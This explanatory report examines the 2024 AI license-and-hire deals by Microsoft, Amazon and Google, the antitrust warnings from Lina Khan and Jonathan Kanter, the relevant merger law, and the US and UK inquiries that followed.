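# Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter's 2024 warnings on AI license-and-hire deals

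## How the 2024 license-and-hire deals worked and why no merger filing was made

Lina Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2021 to January 2025, and Jonathan Kanter led the Antitrust Division of the US Justice Department from 2021 to December 2024. The two agencies share enforcement of federal merger law. In 2024 both officials publicly warned that the agencies may examine an arrangement as an acquisition when a large technology company licenses an AI start-up's technology and hires away its key staff, even if the company never buys the start-up.

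Three license-and-hire deals took place between March and August 2024. Microsoft made one with Inflection, the developer of the chatbot Pi. Amazon made one with Adept, which was building software agents to carry out office tasks, and Google made one with Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots based on real or fictional people. Journalists called these deals "reverse acqui-hires". An acqui-hire is the purchase of a company mainly for its staff. *Big AI's 'reverse acqui-hire' deals get more scrutiny* (Meyer, 2024) explained that the reverse kind leaves out the purchase. John Coyle, a law professor who co-wrote a 2013 article on acqui-hiring, objected to the label. He told the Associated Press reporters O'Brien and Parvini that Amazon's deal with Adept was "a straight up poach", and said an acqui-hire is usually a way for a failing company to save face.

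### What changes hands

American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector* describes the usual sequence. The large company takes a nonexclusive license to the start-up's technology, so the start-up can still use it and license it to others. The founders and leading engineers resign, and the large company immediately hires them. Often it also pays the start-up for a promise not to sue over the hiring. The start-up gives much of the money to its investors and continues as a separate, smaller business.

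In a license-and-hire deal, the large company buys no shares, so it doesn't pay the start-up's shareholders directly as it would in an ordinary acquisition. Instead, it pays a license fee to the start-up, which passes money on to its investors. Alexandros Kazimirov argues in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, that the large companies wanted the licenses less for the technology than as a way to cash out the venture capital funds, with part of the fee left over to keep the start-up running.

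### Microsoft and Inflection

The best official record of any of the three is the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's merger regulator. Microsoft announced the hiring on March 19, 2024. Beside the job offers, the CMA lists four agreements:

- a nonexclusive license to Inflection's intellectual property, for a fee;
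- a waiver, also for a fee, in which Inflection and its shareholders gave up any claim against Microsoft over the hiring;
- a larger line of credit for Inflection, with fewer limits on how it could spend the money;
- a transition agreement, under which some of the departed staff would help Inflection with engineering for a time.

The CMA redacted every sum in the published version, so the familiar figures come from the press. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024) reported the total, citing one person familiar with the deal. A fuller Bloomberg text in Daily Maverick (2024) splits it into $620 million for the license and around $30 million for the waiver, again citing one unnamed person, and credits The Information with reporting the terms first. The CMA's list confirms two separate payments but not their sizes.

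The number of staff who moved is just as uncertain. Bloomberg wrote that Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's 70 employees, while Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft's Not-Acquisition of Inflection Draws Antitrust Concerns* estimated that 70 people moved in addition to the two departing founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. The CMA had the actual number but withheld it, writing instead "almost all of Inflection's team". About 70 is therefore a fair estimate.

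Maginative's *Microsoft Reportedly Paying Inflection $650 Million for AI Talent and Tech* reports that investors in Inflection's first major round were to receive 1.5 times their money, that those in the $1.3 billion round of 2023 were to receive 1.1 times, and that both groups kept their shares. Microsoft's $650 million cannot have covered all of this, since repaying the 2023 round alone at 1.1 times would take $1.43 billion. *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*, a newsletter item from DeepLearning.AI, says Inflection would add its own cash. Inflection was also asking CoreWeave, its cloud computing supplier, for a partial refund, according to Daily Maverick.

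### Amazon, Google and the comparison

Adept was already looking for a buyer or partner before its deal with Amazon. Garfinkle and Goldman (2024) reported in *AI startup Adept has been in talks with Microsoft, sources say* that the company had raised more than $400 million and struggled to win major customers. Two of their sources said Adept had signed a term sheet with Microsoft for something other than a standard acquisition. Microsoft replied that it had "zero intent to purchase the company in whole or in part", which would have been consistent with a license-and-hire deal. Later that month, Amazon hired Adept's chief executive, David Luan, and four other co-founders, and took a nonexclusive license, as GeekWire reported.

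Of the three deals, Adept's has the least clear price. Haekens (2026), in *Reverse Acquihires in AI*, gives the license fee as $25 million and notes that this is low for a start-up valued at $1 billion. But Semafor, citing people briefed on the matter, reported that the $25 million would go to the remaining company, and that investors would also roughly recover the $414 million they had put in, using money from Amazon. PYMNTS's *AI Firms Seek Big Tech Rescues as Enthusiasm Wanes* cites a Wall Street Journal figure of $300 million for the license, and Haekens also notes a New York Times report of at least $330 million in total. These larger sums fit Semafor's account, in which Adept kept $25 million and Amazon paid more than ten times that amount.

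Haekens puts Character.AI's license fee at $2.7 billion and says 30 of its 130 employees moved to Google along with the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, both former Google employees. The money bought out the investors and gave the remaining employees cash and shares in the restructured company. PYMNTS reported that the buyout valued the company at $2.5 billion, up from a previous valuation of $1 billion. Character.AI's investors therefore made a substantial profit, while Adept's roughly broke even.

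| Deal | Payment | Staff moved | License | Returned to investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Inflection, March 2024 | About $650 million: $620 million for the license, $30 million for the waiver | Almost all of about 70 | Nonexclusive | 1.1 or 1.5 times their investment |
| Amazon–Adept, June 2024 | $300 million for the license, or at least $330 million in total; about $25 million stayed with Adept | About two-thirds | Nonexclusive | Roughly the $414 million invested |
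| Google–Character.AI, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | 30 of 130, and the founders | Nonexclusive | Buyout at a $2.5 billion valuation |

Almost every sum in the table goes back to unnamed sources.

### The filing test

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act (HSR Act) requires companies to notify both the FTC and the Justice Department before they close an acquisition above a set value, so that the agencies can review the deal while they can still stop it. Redmond Channel Partner reported that the threshold for 2024 was $119.5 million. Microsoft paid Inflection more than five times that amount.

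Even a large deal requires a filing only if the buyer acquires something the Act covers, which American Action Forum lists as voting shares, assets, or an interest that gives control of an unincorporated business. The filing requirement depends on the value of those things rather than the total paid.

Microsoft bought no shares in Inflection through the March 2024 agreements, though according to the CMA it had invested in earlier fundraising rounds. The license was nonexclusive, and Microsoft told the CMA that Inflection still owned all its products and intellectual property and could license them to anyone. An exclusive license would have looked more like a sale, because it shuts out other users. A company does not own its employees, and in Microsoft's account each person it hired from Inflection resigned and accepted an individual offer, with no minimum number required to accept. On the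 usual reading, then, Microsoft spent $650 million and acquired nothing that counts toward the $119.5 million filing threshold.

The same reasoning applies to the other two deals, including Google's, even though Character.AI's investors gave up their shares in that deal. According to Haekens, the company's employees ended up owning it, not Google. Lawyers disagree about whether a whole team hired along with a license counts as an asset. Under an HSR regulation called the avoidance rule, the agencies must also disregard a structure that companies chose in order to avoid filing.

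A deal that needs no filing can still be illegal, because Section 7 of the Clayton Act bans any acquisition of stock or assets that may substantially lessen competition. The HSR Act governs only advance notice to the agencies, and they can sue under Section 7 years after a deal closes. Kazimirov writes that to win, the government would have to define the market, show a reasonable probability of harm and prove that the deal caused it. He doubts that it could easily do this for any one of the three deals taken alone, because nobody knows what a young start-up would have become. He considers Google's deal the most likely of the three to be anticompetitive and Amazon's the least likely.

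Late enforcement is also difficult in practice. American Action Forum points out that license-and-hire deals close so fast that the agencies would probably have to unwind a finished transaction. A court can order the sale of a factory or a brand, but Kazimirov holds that it cannot and should not restrict where engineers work.

### Why the companies chose this structure

Microsoft told the CMA that it did not want the rest of Inflection. It said it already had a chatbot, Copilot, and had no use for a second one, for Pi's users or for another trademark. It said it wanted the license so that its new staff could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. According to Garfinkle and Goldman, a spokesperson had said in March that the payment would make investors whole and head off claims that the new employees were taking trade secrets with them. Microsoft denied that it had arranged the deal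 to avoid the antitrust authorities. Semafor reported that Amazon did not regard the Adept deal as an acquisition, because it had no interest in owning Adept's business and technology.

These explanations are plausible but seem incomplete. The CMA read Microsoft's internal documents and concluded that they supported the company's account "to an extent". It added that some of them pointed to further motives, which it redacted from the published decision.

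License-and-hire deals are also faster than mergers. A merger can take months or years, while a license-and-hire deal puts the new employees to work inside the large company within weeks, according to the American Action Forum. That speed matters in a field where a leading model may be out of date within the year. The deals also limit liability, because a company that buys another takes on its debts, contracts and lawsuits, while a licensee normally does not. This protection is incomplete. Families who sued over harm to their children named Google as well as Character.AI, and Fortune (2026) reported in January 2026 that both companies were settling.

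Haekens accepts that the structure saves time but doubts that this was the main motive, citing a New York Times report in which people involved in the deals spoke of wanting to avoid regulatory scrutiny. Coyle thought the same of Amazon. American Action Forum, a critic of Khan and Kanter, agrees that companies were avoiding review but partly blames the agencies. According to a 2025 research paper it cites, there were five challenges to acquisitions of start-ups in 2011–2019, or 2 percent of all challenges, and 14 in 2020–2023, or 15.2 percent. The later period begins before Khan or Kanter took office, so they were not responsible for all of the rise. Still, companies had more reason to fear a challenge in 2024 than ten years earlier.

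### What became of the three start-ups

On the day of the deal, Inflection AI announced in *The new Inflection* (2024) that Sean White would be chief executive and that it would concentrate on building custom models for companies. Five months later it capped free use of Pi, its consumer chatbot, as Axios reported in *Inflection caps its Pi chatbot amid enterprise pivot* (2024). Pi never closed, although accounts of the deal often say that Inflection abandoned it at this point, which was nearly true for a while. In July 2026 Inflection AI (2026) announced an updated version of Pi with better voice and memory, along with a new consumer product, Pi Journeys. It now runs Pi on "custom fine-tuned models", a more modest undertaking than training large models from scratch, as Suleyman's team had done.

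AWSInsider (2024) reported that about 20 people remained at Adept after Amazon's hiring, with Zach Brock, the former head of engineering, as chief executive. By August 2025 only four people were left, according to a Bloomberg report that Haekens cites.

Character.AI lasted longest as a consumer business. After the Google deal, it stopped developing its own models because it could no longer afford to train them, Haekens writes. It then faced lawsuits, the first over Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after sexualized conversations with one of its chatbots. In October 2025, the company announced it was cutting off minors' access to its characters, according to Nolan (2025), *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*. On October 12, 2026, it filed for bankruptcy in Delaware with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With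 $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

In a court application quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), Character.AI blamed its bankruptcy on high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". A debtor has its own reasons to favor one explanation over another, and losing both founders and nearly a quarter of its staff in the Google deal probably hurt the company. But the costs and lawsuits were real, and either might have bankrupted it even if the founders had stayed.

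The bankruptcy auction also set a price for what Google had left behind. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named a winning bidder for its platform, brand and models at just over $32 million. Disney won a nonexclusive, perpetual license to some of the intellectual property, and certain legal claims, for $20 million. Google had paid $2.7 billion for its nonexclusive license two years earlier. The two prices are not strictly comparable, because AI technology loses value quickly and bankrupt companies sell cheaply, but such a wide gap is consistent with Kazimirov's view that Google was paying mostly for something other than the technology.

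## What Khan and Kanter said in 2024, and whether the law supports it

Khan and Kanter gave their warnings in conference appearances, speeches and interviews between spring and autumn 2024. Most of what they said was about competition in AI generally, and only a few sentences bear directly on license-and-hire deals.

### The remarks in order

In spring 2024, Khan and Kanter spoke at the Stigler Center's antitrust conference in Chicago. The moderator, Guy Rolnik, asked whether Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon would take over AI, whether that was dangerous or inevitable, and what the officials could do, according to ProMarket's transcript. Kanter talked mostly about data. He said competition in AI may already be at its peak if a few companies hold most of the data. Khan then said the FTC was scrutinizing some investments and partnerships, partly to make sure "they're not a way to sidestep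 merger review".

Khan named no deal and did not mention hiring. Her words fit Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at least as well as its deal with Inflection. *FTC Chair Lina Khan plans to go after Big Tech's 'mob boss'* (Daniel, 2024) quotes her as already fearing in January that Microsoft might "gain privileged access" through the OpenAI investment.

Kanter next spoke at a Stanford workshop on May 30. His prepared remarks, which the Justice Department published, are about old laws and new technology. He said the Antitrust Division was examining the AI industry through its enforcement of the Sherman Act, which covers monopolies and collusion, and the Clayton Act, which contains Section 7. His examples were monopolies over creative work and price-fixing by algorithm, and he did not mention hiring.

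Kanter came much closer to the subject in an interview that the Financial Times published around June 6. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *US, Antitrust*, he listed engineering talent among the parts of the industry he was examining, along with chips, data, computing power and cloud services. A week later, the law firm Mintz quoted his key sentences in the passage on acqui-hires in *FTC and DOJ Divide Responsibility over AI Antitrust Oversight*. Kanter said that if "the form is different but the substance is the same", the agencies "will not hesitate to act". He added that enforcers look at the raw materials a company needs to make a product, and that "steel or engineers" fit the traditional approach.

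On June 11 Khan spoke at StrictlyVC, a TechCrunch event in Washington. She said it was more effective to go after the "mob boss" than the henchmen, meaning the FTC should bring cases where it sees the biggest harm. She also stressed that existing laws apply to AI and that enforcers should deal with monopolistic threats early, according to Akin Gump's *FTC Chair Comments on FTC Approach to AI* (2024).

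Khan raised the subject of talent again on July 25, when she spoke to founders at Y Combinator, a start-up incubator in San Francisco. In *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan* (2024), she described start-ups that had raised money and then could not grow "because the talent pool is locked up by the dominant players". Her remedy was the FTC's new ban on noncompete clauses, which she said would let 30 million Americans move freely between employers. A federal judge in Texas later blocked the ban. Her argument is in tension with a warning about license-and-hire deals, in which the engineers do move, because banning noncompetes makes it easier both for a start-up to hire from Google and for Google to hire a start-up's whole team.

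In October Khan discussed AI acquisitions on the No Priors podcast, in *The Sheriff of Silicon Valley* (2024). The same month Bloomberg published Eidelson and Chafkin's interview with her, *Lina Khan on a Second FTC Term, AI, Price Gouging, Data Privacy* (2024). Asked how her merger policy had affected Silicon Valley, she said most mergers were going ahead normally, and that a start-up would probably not break the law "as long as you're not selling to the monopolist".

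Neither official called the Inflection deal unlawful in these remarks. Kanter's statement was conditional, and Khan explained in Chicago why the FTC was looking at certain deals but didn't say what it had found. Eidelson and Chafkin report that Reid Hoffman, who co-founded Inflection and sat on Microsoft's board, called the deal "100% legal" but added that he "wasn't in the room" for the negotiation.

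### Deals without a filing, and deals already closed

The government could bring two claims against a license-and-hire deal. It could say that the companies broke the HSR Act by closing without notifying the agencies, and seek a penalty without proving harm to competition. Or it could say that the deal violated Section 7, in which case it would have to prove likely harm. Kanter's remark about form and substance could support either claim.

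Section 7 applies with or without a filing. *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger*, Nina Fridman's 2026 comment in The University of Chicago Law Review, explains that the section predates the filing requirement. Congress passed it in 1914 to cover purchases of stock and extended it to purchases of assets in 1950, because companies had been buying assets instead of stock to avoid it. The HSR Act added the filing requirement in 1976, after the agencies had found how hard it was to separate companies that had already combined. In a 1957 case against the chemical company DuPont, the Supreme Court held that an "acquisition" includes keeping what one has bought as well as buying it, so the government can wait to sue until the harm appears.

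The agencies use this power. *Do Reverse Acquihires Really Evade Antitrust Review?*, an article in the newsletter Competition on the Merits by a critic of Khan's record, cites mergers of rural hospitals and other deals below the filing threshold that the agencies have examined, sometimes after customers complained. The FTC also sued Meta over an acquisition that the agency had reviewed and cleared a decade earlier. Khan and Kanter were right on this point, and their critics agree.

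The avoidance rule, 16 C.F.R. 801.90, concerns the duty to file. The FTC says that when companies adopt a "transaction or device" to escape that duty, the agencies "will look through the structure to the substance of the transaction". Kanter nearly paraphrased this in his comments to the Financial Times.

Courts have said little about the rule, because the government has seldom enforced it and most cases have ended in settlements. The best recent example is a 2019 case against Canon and Toshiba, which Fridman describes. Canon wanted to buy a Toshiba subsidiary. Toshiba sold all of the subsidiary's voting shares to a company created for the deal for $900, and at the same time sold Canon a single nonvoting share for $6 billion. That company was to hold the subsidiary until Canon could take full control. Canon and Toshiba paid $5 million to settle.

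The agencies could easily disregard that structure because Canon was buying a company and had concealed only the timing. After Microsoft's deal, by contrast, Inflection's shareholders still owned the company. The avoidance rule lets the agencies disregard a structure used to conceal an acquisition, but they still have to find that the underlying deal was an acquisition of stock or assets.

They would also have to show that the companies chose the structure to avoid filing. Competition on the Merits proposes asking whether the companies would have done the same deal if filing had not been a factor, and answers that in most cases they "unequivocally" would. That is too confident, since people involved in such deals have talked about wanting to avoid regulators. The answer probably differs from deal to deal.

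### Whether know-how and a team are assets

Since the buyers took no shares, both legal claims depend on the word "assets". Courts have read it broadly. In a 1960 Section 7 case against Columbia Pictures, a federal court in New York described "acquire" and "assets" as "generic, imprecise terms" and said the test was pragmatic. It added that an item could count as an asset even if accountants did not treat it as one.

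The agencies have been more conservative in HSR practice. They usually measure a deal by its tangible assets, such as land and machinery, and tend to leave out research in progress, goodwill and staff. Fridman considers this out of date. She cites research showing that the intangible assets companies acquired in 2019 were worth nearly eight times as much as the tangible ones.

Fridman's main evidence that know-how is an asset comes from divestiture orders. When a merger threatens competition, the government often requires the merging companies to sell part of their business to someone who can compete with them, and the order lists what they must hand over. Orders involving Bayer, Anheuser-Busch and the cinema chain AMC listed know-how. A 2019 FTC order involving US Foods listed business information, defined to include the "unwritten knowledge of employees". Fridman argues that if one company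 can be made to sell know-how, another can acquire it. In her view, Microsoft acquired Inflection's know-how by hiring its employees.

The analogy is imperfect because a company under a divestiture order sells a business along with its know-how, while Inflection sold no business and kept its code, its chatbot and the right to use both. Many of the definitions also come from settlements, where a company eager to complete its merger has little reason to dispute the definition of an asset.

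An older document in her footnotes may be more useful to the government because it deals with the HSR Act itself. In a 1990 informal interpretation, the official John Sipple agreed that the Act still covered a deal after the parties had reduced it to only intangible assets, including trade secrets, know-how and goodwill. But that deal was openly a purchase, so the interpretation doesn't settle whether hiring people counts as one.

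Fridman accepts that merger review might be inappropriate if a large company simply offered people better jobs and paid their old employer nothing. But Microsoft paid Inflection $620 million for a nonexclusive license. Publicly known licenses for AI training data run from $500,000 to $50 million a year, and as of 2018 the highest upfront fee for a license to a blockbuster drug was $240 million, so she infers that Microsoft was buying more than permission to use some models.

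Data and drugs are rough comparisons for AI models, as she partly concedes, but the inference is reasonable for Inflection and stronger for Character.AI, at $2.7 billion. Adept is harder to judge because the reported fees for its license range from within her benchmarks to above them. A high price also doesn't prove that a company acquired anything, since it may have paid to avoid a lawsuit.

Competition on the Merits takes the opposing view, that these deals usually look "a lot more like an employment contract" than an acquisition. Unlike a factory, an engineer can resign after the deal. The newsletter cites evidence that people who arrive through acqui-hires leave their new employers at much higher rates than other workers, so a rival that lost a team can bid for it again. Character.AI's founders had left Google before they returned. Fridman cites newer research that hiring a whole team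 together makes its members more likely to stay. Both findings may be true, since the first compares acqui-hired staff with ordinary recruits and the second compares ways of acqui-hiring.

### Whether the license is an asset

The licenses seem easier to challenge, since everyone agrees that intellectual property can be an asset. The FTC treats a transfer of patent rights in a drug as an asset acquisition even if the seller keeps a limited right to manufacture, and a federal appeals court upheld that rule in 2015. Fridman concludes that a license need not be fully exclusive to count as an acquisition. But in that example the seller may manufacture only for the buyer, a much narrower right than Inflection's right to license its models to anyone. The court also deferred to the FTC's reading of the statute, and the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024.

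For other industries, guidelines that both agencies issued in 2017 apply merger analysis to exclusive licenses, and to nonexclusive ones that are "exclusive in fact". A court might treat Microsoft's license as exclusive in fact if Inflection had stopped using its own technology after the deal. But Inflection went on running Pi, which weakens that argument.

Fridman herself thinks an attack on the licenses would eventually fail even if a court accepted it once, because companies could pay less for the license and more for the promise not to sue, as Microsoft did on a small scale with its $30 million waiver. She therefore wants the agencies to judge the whole transaction. Competition authorities in the European Union, Germany and the UK all took that approach to the Inflection deal and found it was a merger under their own laws. Those laws do not use the American test of stock or assets, so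 the authorities' findings can encourage a US court to take the same approach but do not bind it.

She also wants the agencies to write clear, narrow rules based on the money paid, the share of staff who move, and whether the large company carries on the start-up's former business. Otherwise, every group of departing employees might raise a filing question. The proposal is sensible, but the need for it weakens any case about the 2024 deals. The companies had no such rules to follow when the deals closed, and the agencies had long paid little attention to intangible assets other than intellectual property. A court would probably hesitate to penalize Microsoft for misjudging a duty that no one had spelled out.

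### Whether the deals escaped review at all

Competition on the Merits disputes the premise behind the warnings and argues that these deals never escaped antitrust review, because the agencies can investigate and sue without a filing. The author is certain that the agencies had teams reviewing the Inflection and Character.AI deals, but the article gives no evidence. The article adds that an agency that acts quickly can ask a court to halt a deal before it closes.

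The newsletter also argues that Khan and Kanter did not drive companies to this structure, because they were no tougher on start-up acquisitions than earlier officials. But American Action Forum cites figures showing a rising number of challenges to such acquisitions, and Khan herself described a change. She told the Chicago conference that dealmakers used to consider antitrust risk at the end of the process, if at all, and now considered it from day one, which she called "a huge win". If she was right, this change also gave companies a reason to look for deals that needed no filing.

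According to Competition on the Merits, the structure lets the buyer be sure of closing quickly and gives it a more favorable hearing if the government sues later, because courts want stronger evidence against a finished deal than against a proposed one. These large advantages are much of what companies would hope to gain by avoiding review. The newsletter's argument therefore corrects the claim that license-and-hire deals are beyond the law, which neither official made, but does little to rebut Khan's worry that they sidestep merger review.

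The newsletter is also unconvincing when it suggests that, if the government wins, a license-and-hire deal should be easier to undo than a merger because there are no physical assets to separate. Fridman thinks a team is very hard to extract once a large company has absorbed it, and she has the better argument, since a court cannot make the engineers go back.

### Proving harm to competition

Even if a judge accepted that Microsoft had acquired assets, the government would have to show that the deal may substantially lessen competition. The government can rely on predictions when it challenges a proposed merger, but Competition on the Merits explains that judges can compare the market before and after a finished one. If products improved or prices fell, they will want compelling evidence that things would have gone much better without the deal.

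Inflection had more than a million users and a valuation above $4 billion, so its chatbot, Pi, was a plausible competitor to Microsoft's Copilot. But the government would need evidence that Pi would have become an important competitor, and that users ended up with worse or more expensive chatbots because it did not. Microsoft's internal documents would matter a great deal, especially any that described Inflection as a threat.

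Another theory concerns the labor market for engineers. Fridman cites economic research showing that acqui-hires can leave fewer employers competing for specialized staff, which lets the remaining ones hold down pay. To use this theory, the government would have to define a labor market narrow enough for one team to matter and then show an effect on wages. That would be hard in AI, where researchers were negotiating pay packages of $250 million, according to a 2025 New York Times report that Fridman cites.

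Some economists worry instead about "talent hoarding", in which a large company hires a team that would have been more productive elsewhere. Competition on the Merits questions whether this is an antitrust problem, because the loss comes from a poor match between workers and employer, and antitrust law deals only with losses from reduced competition. Models of talent hoarding also assume that the large company finds the team before anyone else does, which is implausible for people as well known as Suleyman or Shazeer. The antitrust argument would be more promising with evidence that a buyer hired a team to keep it from a particular rival, and that the rival could not find comparable people.

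Fridman leaves open whether any of the 2024 deals harmed competition, and accepts that the agencies might have approved them all. She objects that the agencies had no chance to decide before the engineers moved.

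## The inquiries into the Inflection, Adept and Character.AI deals

US officials questioned the companies after the engineers had moved. According to press reports, the FTC was looking into the Inflection and Adept deals by the summer of 2024, while Khan was chair, and the Justice Department was examining the Character.AI deal by May 2025, after Kanter had left. Neither agency has announced a finding on any of the three deals. Public information about the inquiries comes from unnamed sources, records that reporters saw and the companies' replies. The British, EU and German authorities, by contrast, published their conclusions about the Inflection deal.

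### The FTC and Microsoft–Inflection

The Wall Street Journal broke the news on the evening of June 5, 2024, and most other outlets followed on June 6. Siegler's *Microsoft?* quotes the Journal as citing one person familiar with the matter and records the newspaper had viewed. Those records make this the best supported of the three American reports. The FTC had sent civil subpoenas to Microsoft and Inflection, asking for documents going back about two years. Inflection was founded in March 2022, so the request covered nearly all of its history, including Microsoft's earlier investments.

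The FTC wanted to know how and why Microsoft and Inflection had negotiated the deal, and whether Microsoft had structured it to gain control of Inflection without a government review. If so, the agency could seek a fine and suspend the transaction during a deeper investigation, according to Engadget's *FTC launches an antitrust probe into Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI*. It is unclear what a suspension would have changed by June, when Suleyman's team had been working at Microsoft for more than two months.

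Ted Shelton, Inflection's new chief operating officer, told the Journal that the company was still independent and had new leadership. That is a good answer if the FTC had to show that Microsoft controlled what was left of Inflection, but a weaker one if it only had to show that Microsoft had acquired some of Inflection's assets.

Microsoft told several outlets that the agreements had let it "recruit individuals at Inflection AI and build a team" to speed up work on Copilot, while Inflection continued its own business. It also said it took its reporting duties under the HSR Act seriously and was confident it had complied. The statement contains both sides of the legal argument, since recruiting individuals is ordinary hiring, while taking over a ready-made team looks more like an acquisition. When the UK opened its formal inquiry in July, Microsoft made the broader claim that hiring talent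 promotes competition and "should not be treated as a merger", according to ITPro's *Microsoft swerves anti-trust probe over Inflection AI ‘arrangements’*.

The FTC has not said whether or how its inquiry ended. Staff may have folded it into a much larger investigation of Microsoft. On the night of the Journal's story, The New York Times reported that the two agencies had divided up the AI industry, with the FTC taking Microsoft and OpenAI, as GeekWire noted. Late that year the FTC sent Microsoft a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. Khan signed it personally after her staff had spent more than a year interviewing Microsoft's competitors and business partners, according to Bloomberg's Nylen, Sisco and Bass (2025), in *Trump's FTC moves ahead with broad Microsoft antitrust probe*. Bloomberg saw a copy of the demand.

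Most of the questions in the demand concern how Microsoft licenses its software, especially to customers who want to run it on a rival's cloud. About a third concern AI, and these arose from a worry that Microsoft had canceled some of its own AI projects after investing in OpenAI. Bloomberg had also reported that the FTC was investigating whether Microsoft structured that investment as a partnership to avoid a merger investigation, which is similar to the question about Inflection.

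The larger investigation continued under Andrew Ferguson, President Trump's choice to succeed Khan. Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that the FTC sent demands to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors in early 2026. *Microsoft could be the next Big Tech antitrust target* (Feiner, 2026) cites a person who had read one of these demands. Its stated purpose was to find out whether Microsoft had violated the FTC Act by using unfair methods of competition in cloud services, software and related services. The FTC Act is a separate law from the HSR Act and from Section 7.

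None of these accounts mentions Inflection. The FTC was asking the same company about its AI business in both inquiries, so staff may well have combined them, but nothing in the stated purpose of the larger investigation suggests that they did. The FTC may equally have let the Inflection inquiry lapse. Feiner points out that the agency's two remaining commissioners, both Republicans, could quietly end even the larger investigation, with no Democratic commissioner to object publicly.

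### The FTC and Amazon–Adept

The Adept inquiry was lighter from the start. On July 16, 2024, Reuters' *Exclusive-FTC seeking details on Amazon deal with AI startup Adept, source says* (2024) reported, citing one person familiar with the matter, that the FTC had informally asked Amazon for more details about the deal. Bloomberg (2024) reported the same news that day, citing more than one person, who said the inquiry was at an early stage and might not lead to a full investigation. CNBC confirmed it through its own source. The three outlets may have spoken to some of the same people, but together their reports leave little doubt that the FTC was asking questions.

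The three reports give few details about the FTC's questions. The agency asked about the hiring of Adept's executives and the license, and Reuters linked the request to the agency's growing concern about how companies were structuring AI deals. None of the reports mentions subpoenas or a suspected violation. Amazon and the FTC declined to comment.

In a letter to both agencies, published by Senator Wyden's office, a group of senators went further than the FTC. They argued that Amazon had "effectively acquired the company" by hiring Adept's employees, while avoiding the filing that would have alerted the government.

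No result of this inquiry has become public either. Adept shrank so much over the following year that, even if the FTC had found a violation, there would have been little business left to restore.

### The Justice Department and Google–Character.AI

Bloomberg reported the third inquiry on May 22, 2025, nine months after the deal and about five months after Kanter left office. *Google faces antitrust investigation over deal for AI-fueled chatbots* (Sisco, 2025) cites people with knowledge of the matter, who said that antitrust officials had "recently told Google" they were examining whether it had structured its agreement with Character.AI to avoid formal merger review. The article does not give a start date for the inquiry, so Kanter's staff may have begun it, but his successors decided to pursue it in 2025.

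The investigation was civil. Sisco said that it was in its early stages, that nobody had accused Google of wrongdoing, and that the Justice Department could also consider whether the deal itself was anticompetitive. The inquiry could therefore have led to a claim under the HSR Act or Section 7.

Google said it was happy to answer regulators' questions and that "we have no ownership stake and they remain a separate company". Like Shelton's reply about Inflection, Google's statement addresses shares but not assets. The Justice Department declined to comment.

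Google was in a worse position than Microsoft or Amazon because it had just lost two monopoly cases, over online search and advertising technology. In the search case, the Justice Department had asked the judge to let it examine any AI-related acquisition by Google, even one too small to require a filing.

The department has announced no outcome. Character.AI's bankruptcy limits what the department can achieve, because a court can hardly restore a competitor that has sold its platform at auction. The government could still seek a penalty for a missed filing.

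### The FTC's study of AI partnerships

The FTC's most extensive published work on AI deals in this period came from a study that began before the three deals took place. On January 25, 2024, the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, to supply information for the study. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel companies to provide information for a report without accusing them of anything. Fortune (2024) put the investments under study at more than $19 billion.

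FTC staff published their report on January 17, 2025, in the last days of Khan's term. It covers three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. In each, a large cloud company had invested in an AI developer that remained in business with its own staff.

The staff listed several ways the partnerships might affect competition. One is that they may affect access to computing resources and engineering talent, according to MLex's *US FTC issues report on AI partnerships, investments study* (2025). Another is that they give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others may not have. Khan said in the FTC's press release that such partnerships can "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs".

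The finding about talent supports Khan and Kanter's general point that engineers are an input AI companies compete for, and that a large company's deals can make them harder for others to get. It offers little support beyond that. The staff described possible effects and did not find that anyone had broken the law, which is normal for a 6(b) report. They also studied partnerships in which the developer kept its engineers, whereas Inflection lost nearly all of its staff. Microsoft announced the Inflection hiring almost two months after the FTC sent its orders, and the agency kept the study to the original three partnerships.

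The commissioners voted to release the report, but Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, accepted it only in part, and his Republican colleague Melissa Holyoak joined him. Ferguson took over the agency within days.

### The UK: a merger, but a harmless one

Three European authorities treated the Inflection deal as a merger, but only the UK's CMA examined whether it harmed competition. The other two stopped because they lacked the power to review it.

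The CMA opened its formal investigation on July 16, 2024, and cleared the deal on September 4. It had been asking questions since the spring, and had paused its timetable for about a month because the companies failed to meet its demands for information.

UK merger law applies when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct. An enterprise is all or part of the activities of a business, so a buyer can acquire one without buying a company. It can be hard to distinguish from what the UK Supreme Court calls "bare assets", the equipment and people that any firm could assemble by buying and hiring. The CMA therefore asked whether Microsoft had gained more than bare assets because Inflection's people and technology had already been working together, and whether part of Inflection's business had in effect continued inside Microsoft.

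Microsoft said no to both. It argued that it had acquired factors of production on the labor market, and that Inflection still controlled the commercial future of its own products. It also argued that Inflection's consumer chatbot and planned services for companies were a single business, an "AI studio", which had not continued at Microsoft.

The CMA replied that the core team had continued developing consumer AI at Microsoft, with its projects, priorities and working habits intact. Microsoft could not have got that continuity by hiring the same number of engineers one at a time from different companies. The CMA regarded the team as the core of the business because AI products go out of date quickly without people to develop them. It held that the team and its know-how would have counted as an enterprise even without the license.

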